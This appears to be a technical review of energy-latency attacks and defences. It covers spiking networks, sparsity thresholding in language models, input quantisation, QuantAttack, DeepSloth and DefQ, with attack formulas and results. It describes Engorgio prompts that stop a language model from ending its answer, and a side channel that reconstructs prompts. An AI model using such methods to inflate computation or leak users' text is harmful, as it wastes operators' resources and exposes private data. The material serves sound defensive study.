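Spiking networks provide indirect evidence on whether an attacker can work around a threshold, because every neuron in them has one. Each neuron keeps a running total, its membrane potential, which rises with incoming pulses and decays between them. The neuron sends out a pulse only when this total crosses its firing threshold. On event-driven chips, each pulse triggers one operation for every connection leading out of the neuron, so more pulses use more energy.

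In 2022, three of the researchers behind the 2020 sparsity attack and two colleagues published SpikeAttack, an attack on these networks. According to Raptis and Stratigopoulos, it starts from an ordinary picture, which the system converts into pulses by making brighter pixels fire more often. The attacker makes a small change to the pixel values, tailored to each picture, so that more pulses travel through the network while its answer stays the same.

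SpikeAttack increased the number of pulses by a factor of about 1.7 to 2.5 on networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, while more than about 95 per cent of predictions stayed the same. Gu and colleagues report that energy use rose by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2.

The July 2026 attack by Raptis and Stratigopoulos works on recordings that consist of pulses from the start. For instance, an event camera records a pulse only when the brightness at a pixel changes. The recording holds either a 1 or a 0 at each position and moment, so the attacker has to add or delete whole pulses instead of making slight changes.

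To find which positions to flip, the attack gives each one an adjustable number that determines whether it is flipped. It rounds the result to 0 or 1 before running the network, but ignores the rounding when it calculates which way to adjust the numbers. The attack can therefore work out how to adjust its choices even though the recording can change only in whole steps.

The main part of the score that the attack minimises is

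Σ max(0, T − pulses sent by the neuron)

where the sum runs over all neurons and T is the number of time steps. A neuron can fire at most once per step, so the score reaches zero only when every neuron fires all the time. A second term rewards pulses from the output neuron for the original answer, to keep the label the same. A third discourages the attack from flipping too many positions.

The results varied between the three networks. One recognises handwritten digits recorded by an event camera, another spoken digits, and the third hand gestures.

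| Network | Rise in pulses | Rise in operations | Predictions unchanged | Positions flipped | Time to craft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.87× | 1.50× | 99.5% | 0.8% | 4.6 s |
| Spoken digits | 1.80× | 1.61× | 99.9% | 1.2% | 1.1 s |
| Gestures | 2.46× | 2.60× | 98.5% | 0.1% | 241 s |

The share of positions flipped understates the change. Most positions in these recordings are empty, so flipping 0.1 per cent of them can substantially increase the number of pulses.

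Pulses and operations rose by different amounts because some neurons have more outgoing connections than others. The score counts every pulse equally, whereas the 2020 attack gave more weight to layers that require more computation. An attacker who did the same here could probably add more operations for the same number of pulses.

A monitor that checks only for delay would have missed the attack. Both digit networks reached a final decision earlier on the attacked recordings than on the clean ones, by about 32 and 26 time steps. The gesture network reached its decision about 6 steps later, out of 1,450.

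These attacks show that a known threshold doesn't by itself prevent an attacker from making more neurons active. They also weaken the argument that crossing a threshold must change the answer. In an ordinary network, the attacker can add activations of 0.1, which may have little effect on the prediction. A spiking neuron sends the same full-sized pulse whether it barely crosses the threshold or greatly exceeds it, so the attacker had to add full-sized pulses and still kept almost all of the predictions unchanged.

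A spiking threshold is easier to get round than activation thresholding because a spiking neuron adds up its inputs over time, so several weak ones can together take it over the threshold. Suppose that the threshold is 1, the neuron receives 0.4 at each step, and a tenth of its total leaks away between steps. Its total is 0.40 after the first step, 0.76 after the second and 1.08 after the third, when it fires. Activation thresholding with t = 1 would discard 0.4 every time.

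The spiking networks were also trained with their thresholds, whereas Krithivasan and colleagues add thresholds to a trained network without retraining it. Thresholding could therefore disrupt an ordinary network's answers more than a spiking network's. A more direct experiment would be to raise a spiking network's firing thresholds and repeat the attack. Raptis and Stratigopoulos tested no defences, but list input monitoring and limits on firing rates during training as future work.

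They consider attacking each recording separately impractical on a live sensor because the search takes too long. They instead use the single fixed pattern of flips mentioned earlier, which they built from ten training recordings per class by averaging the changes that would add the most pulses. They left the label out of this calculation because recordings have different labels, and the adjustments needed to preserve them would largely cancel out in the average.

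The fixed pattern raised the number of pulses 1.39-fold on handwritten digits, 1.33-fold on spoken digits and 1.05-fold on gestures. It was also much easier to notice, as only 91, 73 and 89 per cent of predictions stayed the same, respectively, and accuracy fell by 8, 10 and 6 percentage points. An attacker who can't tailor the change to each recording therefore adds less work and causes more mistakes.

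The team estimates that the fixed pattern would waste about 7 watt-hours a year on a gesture network that ran once a second, roughly half the charge of a phone battery. That could matter for a sensor with a tiny battery, but it would make little difference to a device that people charge every night.

An attacker can also target the threshold itself. Raptis and Stratigopoulos describe EOS, a 2024 attack that flips bits in a spiking network's stored firing thresholds by repeatedly accessing nearby memory. Lower thresholds make the neurons fire more readily on every input. The attack requires access to the machine, so someone who can only send inputs can't carry it out. But activation thresholding with one number per layer would have the same weakness, since corrupting that number would switch off the defence for the whole layer.

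### Thresholding in language models

Engineers also set small activations to zero in language models to make them run faster. Each layer of a typical model contains a block of neurons called a feed-forward network, which computes a large set of activations and then multiplies them by a table of weights. Each activation has its own column in the table, and the system doesn't need to read that column if the activation is zero. Skipping whole columns rather than scattered multiplications saves time even on an ordinary GPU with suitable software.

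*SparSEEty* (Jo, Park and colleagues, 2026) explains where the zeros come from. Models that use ReLU or a variant of it naturally produce many zeros. In the models of this kind that the paper measured, a neuron was active for between 1.48 and 25.65 per cent of tokens on average. Other models use smoother functions that almost never give an exact zero. Engineers can replace these functions with ReLU and retrain the model a little, or they can set activations of small magnitude to zero while the model runs. The second method is the same as activation thresholding, except that it also sets small negative values to zero.

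*Resting Neurons, Active Insights* (2025) reports that the language models Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B generated text up to 1.6 times as fast with half of their activations set to zero. The tests used a single NVIDIA A6000 GPU that handled one request at a time. An attack that removed the entire speedup would therefore make each token take up to 1.6 times as long.

Such an attack is possible only if the number of zeros depends on the text. That number can vary if the operator sets fixed thresholds using typical text, since unusual text could push more activations above them. Keeping a fixed number of activations for every token prevents this.

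Removing zeros could increase the work of the feed-forward block by a larger factor than that of the whole model, because the rest of the model has to run anyway. With 1.48 per cent of neurons active, removing every zero would in principle multiply the work of the second table by 68. With 25.65 per cent active, the factor would be 3.9. For a whole model, Jo and colleagues cite an earlier measurement in which skipping zeros reduced the computation of the model OPT-6.7B by 32 per cent. Losing all of that saving would multiply the computation by 1.47.

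Language models appear to tolerate much more thresholding than the image networks of 2020 did. One reason may be that ReLU had already set many activations in those image networks to zero, so thresholding had to remove activations that ReLU had left nonzero. A model with a smoother activation function has no such zeros, but many of its near-zero values may have the same effect as zeros.

Setting small activations to zero distorts the input to later layers. *Resting Neurons, Active Insights* presents a way to compensate for part of this distortion by adding constants to the sums in each layer. For example, if the threshold removes activations that average 0.03 and the next layer would have multiplied them by 2, adding 0.06 restores the average. The constants caused no measurable delay. A similar correction might let an image network use higher thresholds with less loss of accuracy, but its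 effect against a sparsity attack is unknown.

No published attack appears to have tried to slow a language model by pushing its activations above the thresholds. The nearest is *SparSEEty*, in which Jo and colleagues use sparsity to steal text. Their attacker controls the cloud server that hosts a model inside a protected virtual machine. The attacker can't read the machine's memory but can see which parts of it the model accesses, which reveals which neurons are active. The team reconstructed both prompts and responses by watching only 100 neurons in the first layer, scoring above 0.95 on BLEU, a measure of text overlap with a maximum of 1.

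The attack's monitoring slowed the model by 3.7 to 7.2 per cent, a side effect the team tried to keep small. The reconstruction shows that the set of active neurons depends very closely on the text, but not that the number of active neurons varies much, which a cost attack would require. Two sentences could activate completely different neurons and still take the same time.

Attackers also have better options against language models. Most of the attacks Gu and colleagues list for these models lengthen the output. One, Engorgio, uses prompts that discourage the model from ending its answer, which makes outputs about 2 to 13 times as long. Thresholding protects against this no better than it would have protected the translator in the sponge experiments.

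Operators who use thresholding for speed can check their exposure without building an attack. They can run ordinary prose, program code, rare languages and random characters through the model and record the share of activations above the threshold for each. If the share hardly changes, an attacker probably can't slow the model down much. If random characters raise it sharply, anyone can slow the model down by typing them.

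## Quantising the input against attacks on sparsity

Input quantisation rounds the image's pixel values before they reach the network. It differs from the more common practices of quantising the network's weights or activations.

Engineers often store each of a network's weights in 8 bits instead of 32, which saves memory and allows simpler arithmetic. The weights are the same for every image, so this reduces the computing resources that all images need but does little to stop one image from needing more than another.

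Engineers also round the activations, which can restore zeros by accident because rounding to the nearest level turns any activation below half the gap between levels into zero. If activations run from 0 to 6 and the chip stores them in 4 bits, the levels are 0.4 apart, so any activation below 0.2 becomes zero. The effect on sparsity is the same as thresholding at 0.2. With 8 bits, the levels are about 0.024 apart, so an activation of 0.1 stays nonzero.

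Results for one kind of quantisation don't carry over to another. *Defensive Quantization* (2019) studied attacks that cause wrong answers. Quantising the activations of a large CIFAR-10 classifier to 4 bits reduced its accuracy on attacked photographs from 39.3 to 19.0 per cent, and on clean ones from 94.8 to 93.9 per cent. Earlier work, however, had found that rounding the input image was quite effective against such attacks.

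The paper's explanation is that the perturbation grows as it passes through the layers. Rounding removes a small difference between the clean and attacked activations, but enlarges a bigger one by pushing values to the next level. When the team rounded the first layer's output to 3 bits, this changeover came at a perturbation of about 3 steps on the 255-step pixel scale. (DefQ, an input defence for early-exit networks, is a different method despite the similar name.)

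### What rounding does to a perturbation

Krithivasan and colleagues give the rounding formula as

x_q = round(2^k · x) / 2^k

where x is a pixel value between 0 and 1 and k is the number of bits. At k = 4, the levels are multiples of 1/16, or 0.0625. Multiplying a pixel of 0.52 by 16 gives 8.32, which rounds to 8, so the pixel becomes 8/16 = 0.5.

This formula gives 17 levels, from 0/16 to 16/16, which is one more than 4 bits can store. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), the guide to a software library for testing attacks and defences, describes a method that multiplies by 2^k − 1 instead and always rounds down. That gives 16 levels, and 0.52 becomes 7/15 = 0.47. Rounding down darkens the image by about half a level on average, which may reduce accuracy somewhat. An operator who copies a published "4-bit" setting needs to know which formula was used.

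Suppose an attacker brightens a pixel by 8/255, or 0.0314, which is about half the distance between adjacent levels. If the original value is equally likely to lie anywhere between two rounding boundaries, the shift carries it over a boundary 50.2 per cent of the time and is otherwise removed by rounding. But a pixel that crosses a boundary moves by one full level, 0.0625, so the average shift is 0.502 × 0.0625 = 0.0314, the same as before rounding.

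The same holds for any shift smaller than the gap between levels. If the shift is d and the levels are s apart, the pixel crosses a rounding boundary with probability d/s and then moves by s, so it moves by d on average. Coarser rounding makes these jumps less frequent but larger.

The table shows the effect of 4-bit rounding, with shifts measured in steps of 1/255. The last column is the root-mean-square shift, which gives more weight to large shifts because it squares each shift before averaging.

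| Shift before rounding | Pixels that cross a boundary | Average shift afterwards | Root-mean-square shift afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 1 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 25% | 4 | 8.0 |
| 8 | 50% | 8 | 11.3 |
| 16 | 100% | 16 | 16.0 |

The Euclidean distance that limits the 2020 sparsity attack also gives large shifts more weight. If the bounded attack shifts every value in a CIFAR-10 photograph by about 4 steps, rounding would increase the distance between the clean and attacked images from 0.9 to about 1.8.

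These figures assume that pixel values are scattered at random between the boundaries, but most pixels in the MNIST digits are exactly zero. A shift of 7 steps leaves a zero pixel below half a level, so rounding returns it to zero. A shift of 8 steps takes it just past that point, so rounding raises it to 0.0625.

Rounding can restore zeros directly in these images because the first layer multiplies the pixels themselves. If the bounded attack spread its full distance of 0.9 evenly over the 784 pixels, each would change by about 8 steps. On the black background, that change would only just survive 4-bit rounding, but 3-bit rounding would erase it. Larger changes to fewer pixels could survive both.

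### Why rounding can spoil an attack but can't cap its cost

Rounding can weaken an oblivious attack even if it leaves the average shift unchanged. The attack adjusts neighbouring pixels together, each in the direction that raises the sums of the neurons they feed into. Many of those sums end up only just above zero, so a small disturbance such as rounding can push them back below zero.

For example, suppose a neuron adds the first and third of four pixels and subtracts the second and fourth. The attacker shifts every pixel by 0.02 in the direction that raises the sum. The table shows this attack on two patches of an image, with 4-bit rounding.

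| | Patch A | Patch B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean pixels | 0.51, 0.56, 0.38, 0.40 | 0.52, 0.55, 0.40, 0.44 |
| Sum | −0.07 | −0.07 |
| Attacked pixels | 0.53, 0.54, 0.40, 0.38 | 0.54, 0.53, 0.42, 0.42 |
| Sum | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Attacked pixels after rounding | 0.5, 0.5625, 0.375, 0.375 | 0.5625, 0.5, 0.4375, 0.4375 |
| Sum | −0.0625 | 0.0625 |

In patch A, rounding cancels the attack and the neuron outputs zero again. In patch B, the neuron stays active and its activation is six times as large as without the defence. The outcome depends on where the pixels lie relative to the rounding boundaries, which an oblivious attacker does not take into account.

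Clean images go through the same rounding, which can also turn zeros in their activations into non-zero values. As with thresholding, a test therefore has to measure how much computation clean and attacked images require with the defence switched on.

Rounding doesn't limit the computation an input can require either. An image whose pixels already lie on the 17 levels passes through unchanged and takes exactly as much computation as it would without the defence. There are 17^3072 such images at CIFAR-10's size, so an attacker still has many to choose from.

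Raptis and Stratigopoulos attacked spiking networks whose input recordings hold only one bit at each position, which is an extreme case of coarse input. The attack still made the networks do much more work. Coarse inputs alone therefore don't prevent a cost attack, although rounded photographs would leave less room to add activity than these nearly empty recordings.

### The 2020 test

Krithivasan and colleagues borrowed input smoothing from research on attacks that cause wrong answers. They cite *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (2017), which rounded images to 3 bits in one defence and compressed them as JPEGs at quality 75 in another. JPEG compression divides an image into small blocks and stores each block's fine detail less precisely, so it may also remove a faint perturbation.

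Krithivasan and colleagues tried input quantisation and JPEG compression against their sparsity attack, hoping to find settings that would mitigate it without losing accuracy. On the smaller of their two CIFAR-10 networks, quantising the input to 4 bits reduced the attack's impact by 5 to 6 per cent and clean accuracy by 5 per cent. JPEG compression at quality 85 gave about the same result. Reducing the attack's impact substantially would take much coarser settings, which they say generally reduce clean accuracy severely.

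As with thresholding, the paper doesn't specify whether the 5 to 6 per cent is a share of the lost zeros or a gain in sparsity in percentage points. The defence helps little in either case. In the earlier example, a CIFAR-10 network takes 1.46 times as long under attack. Restoring 5.5 per cent of the lost zeros would reduce this to 1.43 times, and adding 5.5 percentage points to the sparsity would reduce it to 1.36 times.

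As in the thresholding test, the attacker didn't adapt and the perturbations were unbounded. Rounding is unlikely to remove large perturbations. If the attacker shifts a pixel by 0.3, that is nearly five levels at 4 bits, and the shift after rounding is still either 0.25 or 0.3125. The result is therefore little evidence about faint perturbations, which rounding might remove.

The paper gives numerical results for only one of its four networks and plots the rest. That network has six layers and normally classifies 89.6 per cent of images correctly, so the loss of accuracy may differ for larger models. The paper doesn't mention retraining the network on rounded images, which might have reduced the loss. No later test of input quantisation against a sparsity attack appears to have been published.

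Larger perturbations also survive quantisation better in attacks meant to cause wrong answers. In *David and Goliath*, Costa and Pinto (2024) crafted attacks on full-precision networks and applied them to versions with 8-bit weights and activations, as used on microcontrollers. On CIFAR-10, an attack that changed images by an average Euclidean distance of 0.08 reduced accuracy to 6.6 per cent on the full-precision network and 78.4 per cent on the 8-bit one. A different attack, with a distance of 0.17, reduced accuracy to 7.1 and 9.8 per cent respectively.

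The two attacks work differently, so distance may not explain the whole gap. But Costa and Pinto found a similar pattern with defences that clean the input, which worked very well on small perturbations and failed on larger ones. Both of these distances are well below the 0.9 that the bounded sparsity attack may use on CIFAR-10.

There is another reason not to expect a defence against wrong answers to work as well against attacks that increase computation. Removing part of a perturbation may be enough to restore the right label, because the label is a single outcome. The computation in a run is the sum of the work for many thousands of activations, so a defence that returns a tenth of the newly nonzero activations to zero saves only about a tenth of the extra multiplications.

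### Flat images stay flat

Input quantisation should not help against a perfectly flat image. Every pixel has the same colour, so rounding produces another flat image, which still causes many non-zero activations because the convolution responses of flat areas cluster near zero. This is an inference, since *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks* tested no defence that cleans the input, and there appears to be no other test of such a defence against flat images.

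The pixels in that study's nearly flat images vary around an average brightness by an amount that is small compared with the distance between 4-bit levels. Rounding sends almost all of them to the same level if the average lies near the middle of a rounding interval, which makes the image flatter. If the average lies near a boundary, rounding splits the pixels between two levels and makes the image rougher.

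Müller and Quiring searched for the best average brightness for each network. The last column below is calculated from their settings, not measured.

| Average brightness | Networks | Values that 4-bit rounding sends to a second level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | ResNet-50, ResNet-101, DenseNet-161, MobileNetV2 | almost none |
| 0.1 | ResNet-18 | 21% |
| 0.3 | DenseNet-121, DenseNet-201 | 0.8% |

ResNet-18 is the exception because the average brightness of its images, 0.1, is close to the rounding boundary at 0.09375. Rounding raises their standard deviation from 2 to about 6.5 steps. That would probably weaken the attack somewhat, since Müller and Quiring got the best results with very little variation. But they also found that average brightness hardly matters, so an attacker could move it to 0.125, the middle of an interval, where rounding would send fewer than one value in 10,000 to another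 level.

Rounding might also help an operator spot repeated images, because it makes many of the nearly flat ones identical or nearly so. The attacker could respond by changing the colour, since 17 levels for each of red, green and blue allow 4,913 flat images, and images made of several flat areas allow far more.

JPEG compression could even strengthen the attack slightly, because it stores the average brightness of each block accurately but tends to discard faint variation, which would make a nearly flat image flatter. An operator could check this easily by making a hundred nearly flat images, rounding or compressing them, and recording the share of non-zero activations before and after.

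### When the network's own quantisation makes the cost vary

Some systems choose the precision of their arithmetic while the network runs. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues list this technique, called dynamic quantisation, among those that adapt the computation to the input. It can create a new kind of input-dependent cost, which an attacker can raise without reducing the number of zeros.

A popular example is LLM.int8(), a method for running transformers, the type of network behind most language models and many recent image models. Most activations in these networks are small, but a few are very large, and 8-bit rounding can't represent both well. If the levels have to stretch to 60, they are about 0.5 apart, and an activation of 0.2 becomes zero. LLM.int8() therefore handles the large values separately. Its input to each layer is a table with one row for each patch of the image and one column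 for each feature. It takes three steps:

1. Find every column that contains at least one value with a magnitude above 6.
2. Multiply those columns by their weights in 16-bit arithmetic and all the others in 8-bit arithmetic.
3. Convert the 8-bit results back to 16 bits and add the two parts together.

A single value above 6 therefore puts its whole column into 16-bit arithmetic. The image models discussed here divide a picture into 196 patches, so one such value in one patch also moves the other 195 values in that column to 16-bit.

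Baras, Zolfi and colleagues (2023), in *QuantAttack*, designed an attack that creates such values. For each column, it takes the four largest values and, if they are below the threshold of 6, penalises them by

(|x| − 70)²

Lowering this penalty pushes the values up towards 70, a target the team chose by experiment. The penalty excludes values already above 6, so the attack concentrates on raising the rest. A second term keeps all the class scores close to their original values, to preserve the label. The attack may change each colour value by at most 16 steps out of 255.

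The team tested the attack on two image classifiers, ViT and DeiT. They measured memory, time and energy on a GeForce RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card. The table gives the changes relative to clean images.

| | ViT | DeiT |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit multiplications | 16.8× | 5.3× |
| GPU memory | +17% | +29% |
| GPU time | +9% | +9% |
| Energy | +7% | +6% |
| Predictions unchanged | 90% | 89% |

On the same machine, sponge examples raised GPU time by 2 to 3 per cent and didn't increase energy use. One practical advantage of *QuantAttack* over attacks on sparsity is therefore that it doesn't need zero-skipping hardware.

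Resource use rises much less than the number of 16-bit multiplications because clean images require so few of them. ViT averaged 237 on a clean image and 3,990 on an attacked one. If each of these is one column, even the higher number is only about 5 per cent of the columns in the model's quantised layers. The attack created large values only in the last three of the 12 blocks. Baras and colleagues attribute this to scaling factors learned in training, which shrink the values in the first nine blocks too much for them to reach the threshold.

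The attack works on other transformers, but with smaller effects. It raised GPU time by 5 per cent on OWLv2, which finds objects in images from text descriptions, and by 1 per cent on the speech recogniser Whisper. If the attacker lets the picture turn into obvious noise, memory use can rise by 70 per cent and GPU time by 25 per cent.

An attacker can also increase the computing resources that other people's requests use. A server often processes several images as a batch, and LLM.int8() stacks them into one table, so a large value in one image forces 16-bit arithmetic on the same column for all of them. One attacked image raised memory use by 11.7 per cent in a batch of two and by 3.5 per cent in a batch of 16. The increase is smaller in the larger batch because the clean images already have large values in more columns.

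An image crafted on one of the two classifiers raised memory use on the other by less than 2 per cent. But images crafted on both at once raised memory use by 14 per cent on ViT and 21 per cent on DeiT, and GPU time by 7 and 7.5 per cent respectively. An attacker who can narrow the target down to a few likely models therefore doesn't need to know exactly which one is running.

Rounding the input to 4 bits would probably offer little protection here. The attack's largest allowed change, 16/255, is almost exactly the distance between adjacent 4-bit levels, so a pixel that the attacker shifts by the full amount nearly always moves to the next level, and its shift survives almost unchanged. Baras and colleagues did not test input rounding, but they found that random noise of the same maximum size slightly reduced the number of 16-bit multiplications on ViT, so small errors can remove some large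 values.

One of the two proposed countermeasures is to restrict when and how often the model may use 16-bit arithmetic. In testing, this cut the reported rise in 16-bit multiplications from 1,681 to 251 per cent without reducing accuracy on clean images. (The results table shows that the first figure is the ratio, 16.8 times as many, not the increase.) An operator would need to tune the limit to the particular model and system.

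The other countermeasure is to use larger batches, which dilute the effect of one attacked image. But larger batches also make LLM.int8() less efficient on clean images, because more columns contain at least one large value.

An operator could also switch to static quantisation, which fixes the precision in advance and removes this source of variation. But crafted large values can then change more of the model's predictions. When Baras and colleagues ran their attack without the term that preserves the label, LLM.int8() kept 26 per cent of the original predictions on ViT and 20 per cent on DeiT, while two static methods kept only 10 or 11 per cent.

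## Quantising or compressing the input before early exits and object detectors

Input defences have worked better against two other cost attacks. DeepSloth keeps a network from using its early exits, and the phantom-box attack makes an object detector report many false detections. The successful defences include forms of JPEG compression, which rounds the strengths of pixel patterns instead of individual pixel values.

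### How DeepSloth keeps every exit unsure

Hong and colleagues designed DeepSloth to flatten the probabilities at every exit at once by minimising

L(v) = Σ CE(Fᵢ(x + v), u)

where x is the image, v is the change added to it and Fᵢ gives the probabilities at exit i. The sum runs over all the intermediate exits. The target u is a completely flat answer, which with ten classes means a probability of 0.1 for each. CE is the cross-entropy, which is lowest when the exit's probabilities match the target.

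A uniform probability distribution has the lowest possible top probability and the highest possible entropy, so the attack works against both of the usual stopping rules. The attacker doesn't need to know the threshold.

In each round, the search moves every colour value by 0.002 in the direction that lowers the score. It keeps the total change to any value within 0.03 on a scale of 0 to 1, or just under 8 steps out of 255. Thirty rounds are enough. On one V100 graphics card, altering all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test photographs took 44 seconds, whereas the sparsity attack took 20 minutes per image.

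The attack removed almost all the computational savings from early exits. On CIFAR-10, it cut the efficacy of VGG-16 from 0.77 to 0.01. The efficacy of MSDNet, a network designed with exits from the start, fell from 0.89 to 0.06.

Efficacy is the area under a curve that plots the share of images that have exited against the share of the full computation used so far, so one minus the efficacy is about the average share of the full computation that an image needs. By this estimate, the attack raised the average share from 23 to 99 per cent for VGG-16 (4.3-fold) and from 11 to 94 per cent for MSDNet (8.5-fold).

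The standard attack also reduced VGG-16's accuracy from 88 to 13 per cent, which an operator would soon notice. But when the team shifted the target slightly towards the correct label, accuracy stayed at 81 per cent and efficacy was still only 0.02.

An attack can increase delay by more than it increases computation if the later layers run in the cloud. Hong and colleagues split MSDNet at its first exit, and sending an image on to the cloud added a network delay of about 11 milliseconds. Normally, 5 per cent of CIFAR-10 images went to the cloud, and the average delay was 0.5 milliseconds. DeepSloth raised the share to 96 per cent and the average delay to about 11 milliseconds. On Tiny ImageNet, where 67 per cent of images already went to the cloud, the delay rose only from 7.4 to 11 milliseconds.

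Attackers with less knowledge or less control over each image do much worse. A single change applied to every CIFAR-10 image reduced VGG-16's efficacy only to 0.62 and MSDNet's to 0.85. Images crafted on MSDNet reduced VGG-16's efficacy to 0.63, while images crafted on VGG-16 barely affected MSDNet.

### How DefQ compresses the image

Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) describe *DefQ* as the first defence against this attack. They assume that the operator can't retrain the model, perhaps because a vendor supplied it, so the defence changes only the image. It fits into the JPEG compression that many cameras already perform.

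JPEG represents each block of 8 by 8 pixels as a sum of 64 fixed patterns, ranging from a uniform block to a fine checkerboard. The discrete cosine transform calculates how much of each pattern the block contains, and these 64 amounts are the block's coefficients.

JPEG then divides each coefficient by a step size and rounds the result. The step sizes come from a quantisation table with one entry per pattern. With a step of 40, a coefficient of 15 becomes 0, and one of 130 becomes 3, which decodes to 120. DefQ uses its own table, which the operator builds in advance:

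1. Take a set of clean images and craft a DeepSloth version of each.
2. Split both versions into blocks and calculate their coefficients.
3. For each pattern, calculate (|clean coefficient| + 1) / (|attacked coefficient| + 1) and average this ratio over all the blocks.
4. Rescale the 64 averages to lie between 20 and 60, and use them as the step sizes.

In a sample of 1,000 images, the attack changed the middle frequencies most and the lowest frequencies, including average brightness, only slightly. (Frequency here means how quickly a pattern alternates between light and dark.) The table is meant to remove these changes.

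However, the formula in the paper appears to work the wrong way round. The ratio is 10/20, or 0.5, if the attack raises a coefficient from 9 to 19, and 2 if it lowers one from 19 to 9. The patterns that the attack strengthens would therefore tend to get the smallest steps and be rounded least. Anyone who reimplements DefQ should try the ratio both ways.

The exact quantisation table may not matter much. When Qiu and colleagues widened the range of step sizes from 20–60 to 20–100, VGG-16's efficacy under attack rose only from 0.53 to 0.55. They take this as support for measuring the attack's signature. But they didn't compare DefQ with an ordinary JPEG table or with a single step size for every pattern, so any equally coarse compression might have worked as well.

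A rough calculation suggests why coarse compression could work better than rounding pixels. Pixel values usually lie anywhere between two rounding levels, so rounding doesn't reduce the average shift, as explained earlier. But most coefficients for fine patterns in photographs are close to zero.

DeepSloth can change each colour value by up to 7.65 on a scale of 0 to 255. If this change is spread evenly over the 64 patterns, it moves each coefficient by at most 7.65. Even DefQ's smallest quantisation step, 20, rounds anything below 10 to zero, so a coefficient that started at zero returns to zero.

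Larger coefficients don't get this protection. With a step of 40, a clean coefficient of 58 rounds to 40, but if the attack raises it to 66, it rounds to 80. Rounding therefore enlarges the difference from 8 to 40.

### What DefQ recovered

Qiu and colleagues tested three networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. The results below are for the standard DeepSloth attack, with exit thresholds set so that the network loses at most 5 per cent of its best accuracy. They assumed that the first three exits run on the local device and the rest on a server.

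| Measure | Network | Clean | Clean with DefQ | Attacked | Attacked with DefQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | VGG-16 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.02 | 0.53 |
| | ResNet-56 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.44 |
| | MobileNet | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.55 |
| Left by the third exit | VGG-16 | 55% | 54% | 0% | 26% |
| | ResNet-56 | 20% | 21% | 0% | 7% |
| | MobileNet | 53% | 57% | 0% | 27% |
| Accuracy | VGG-16 | 84% | 82% | 13% | 72% |
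| | ResNet-56 | 80% | 77% | 21% | 69% |
| | MobileNet | 78% | 76% | 21% | 67% |

DefQ recovered 67 to 79 per cent of the lost efficacy, but only 35 to 51 per cent of the lost exits on the local device. Many attacked images therefore exited early, but later than they normally would have. The paper also reports that more than 85 per cent of attacked images exited early with DefQ, but this figure is only for VGG-16 and counts any exit up to the tenth of 14 as early.

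The same results show how much extra work an attack can still cause. The table below compares an attacked image with a clean one, with the defence off for both or on for both. The computation figures use one minus the efficacy as an estimate, and the server figures count the images that didn't leave by the third exit.

| Network | Computation, no defence | Computation, DefQ | Server requests, no defence | Server requests, DefQ |
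|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 4.5× | 2.0× | 2.22× | 1.61× |
| ResNet-56 | 2.3× | 1.2× | 1.25× | 1.18× |
| MobileNet | 5.5× | 2.4× | 2.13× | 1.70× |

DefQ therefore helped most where the attack was worst, but attacked images still took about twice the computation of clean ones on two of the three networks. An operator who sized a server for clean traffic would need up to 70 per cent more capacity if every image were attacked.

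Looser thresholds generally improved the recovery. When the team allowed accuracy to fall by up to 10 per cent, VGG-16's efficacy under attack rose to 0.66 with DefQ. ResNet-56's efficacy fell from 0.44 to 0.41, which is strange because a looser threshold should never make an image exit later. The paper doesn't explain the drop, which may reflect different test images or an error.

DefQ also worked against versions of DeepSloth that limit the change differently, although the team built the table only from the standard version. Recovery was weakest against the version that limits the sum of the changes, which lets the attacker alter a few pixels heavily. At the stricter threshold, this version reduced ResNet-56's efficacy to 0.12 without DefQ and 0.30 with it. The standard attack reduced efficacy further on the undefended network, but only to 0.44 with DefQ. An attacker could therefore do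 more harm to the defended network by choosing a different limit, even without adapting the attack to the table.

DefQ lowered accuracy on clean images by 2 to 3 percentage points. This is a smaller loss than Hong and colleagues found with adversarial training, in which the defender trains the network on attacked images. When they trained VGG-16's exits on DeepSloth images, its efficacy under attack rose from 0.01 to 0.44, but its accuracy on clean images fell from 89 to 72 per cent. The comparison may overstate DefQ's advantage, though, because Qiu and colleagues used images crafted without the defence, whereas in a white-box test of adversarial training the attacker normally crafts images on the retrained network.

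Qiu and colleagues did not measure running time or energy. They argue that the defence adds little overhead because cameras already perform the transform and the rounding, and they leave tests on real devices to future work. This argument doesn't apply to a service that accepts uploaded images. The operator can't rely on the sender's camera to perform these steps, so it would have to compress each image on arrival and count that work as part of the defence's overhead.

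### Why Qiu and colleagues expected DefQ to survive an adaptive attack

The paper gives two main reasons. The first is that an attacker must change the pixels enough to alter the rounded coefficients, which the paper says makes the attack very difficult or even impossible. The second is that rounding isn't differentiable. Its output stays the same for most tiny changes to the input and then jumps, so the attacker can't use ordinary gradients to work out which way to adjust the pixels.

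Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could get round the second obstacle with BPDA (backward-pass differentiable approximation), which runs the real rounding step forwards but uses a smooth substitute when calculating gradients. They say that more advanced methods of hiding gradients, including one of their own, can stop attacks built with BPDA. The earlier work on those methods concerned attacks that cause wrong answers, and they say only that they believe the same would hold for slowdown attacks.

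They didn't try an adaptive attack, so this is a conjecture, though a later test discussed below is relevant to it. DefQ doesn't include the more advanced methods, so even if those methods worked, that wouldn't show that DefQ alone is enough.

The first reason is also weaker against an attacker who knows the table, because they don't have to spread the change over all 64 patterns. Within DeepSloth's limit, putting the whole change into one pattern can move its coefficient by about 50. That is more than half of DefQ's largest step, 60, so it alters the rounded value of a coefficient that starts at zero. Rounding therefore can't remove every change of this size, though this doesn't show that the altered pattern would keep the exits' confidence low.

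### Phantom boxes in object detectors

An object detector draws a box around each object it finds. It first proposes thousands of candidate boxes, and several may surround the same object. Non-maximum suppression removes the duplicates. It discards boxes with low confidence, then keeps the most confident remaining box and deletes every other box that overlaps it too much. It repeats these last two steps with the boxes that remain.

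The work in non-maximum suppression can grow with the square of the number of boxes. If 8,000 boxes all surround the same cat, the first round deletes 7,999 of them and the procedure ends. If none overlap, it has to compare every pair, about 32 million in total. An attacker therefore wants many confident boxes scattered across the image.

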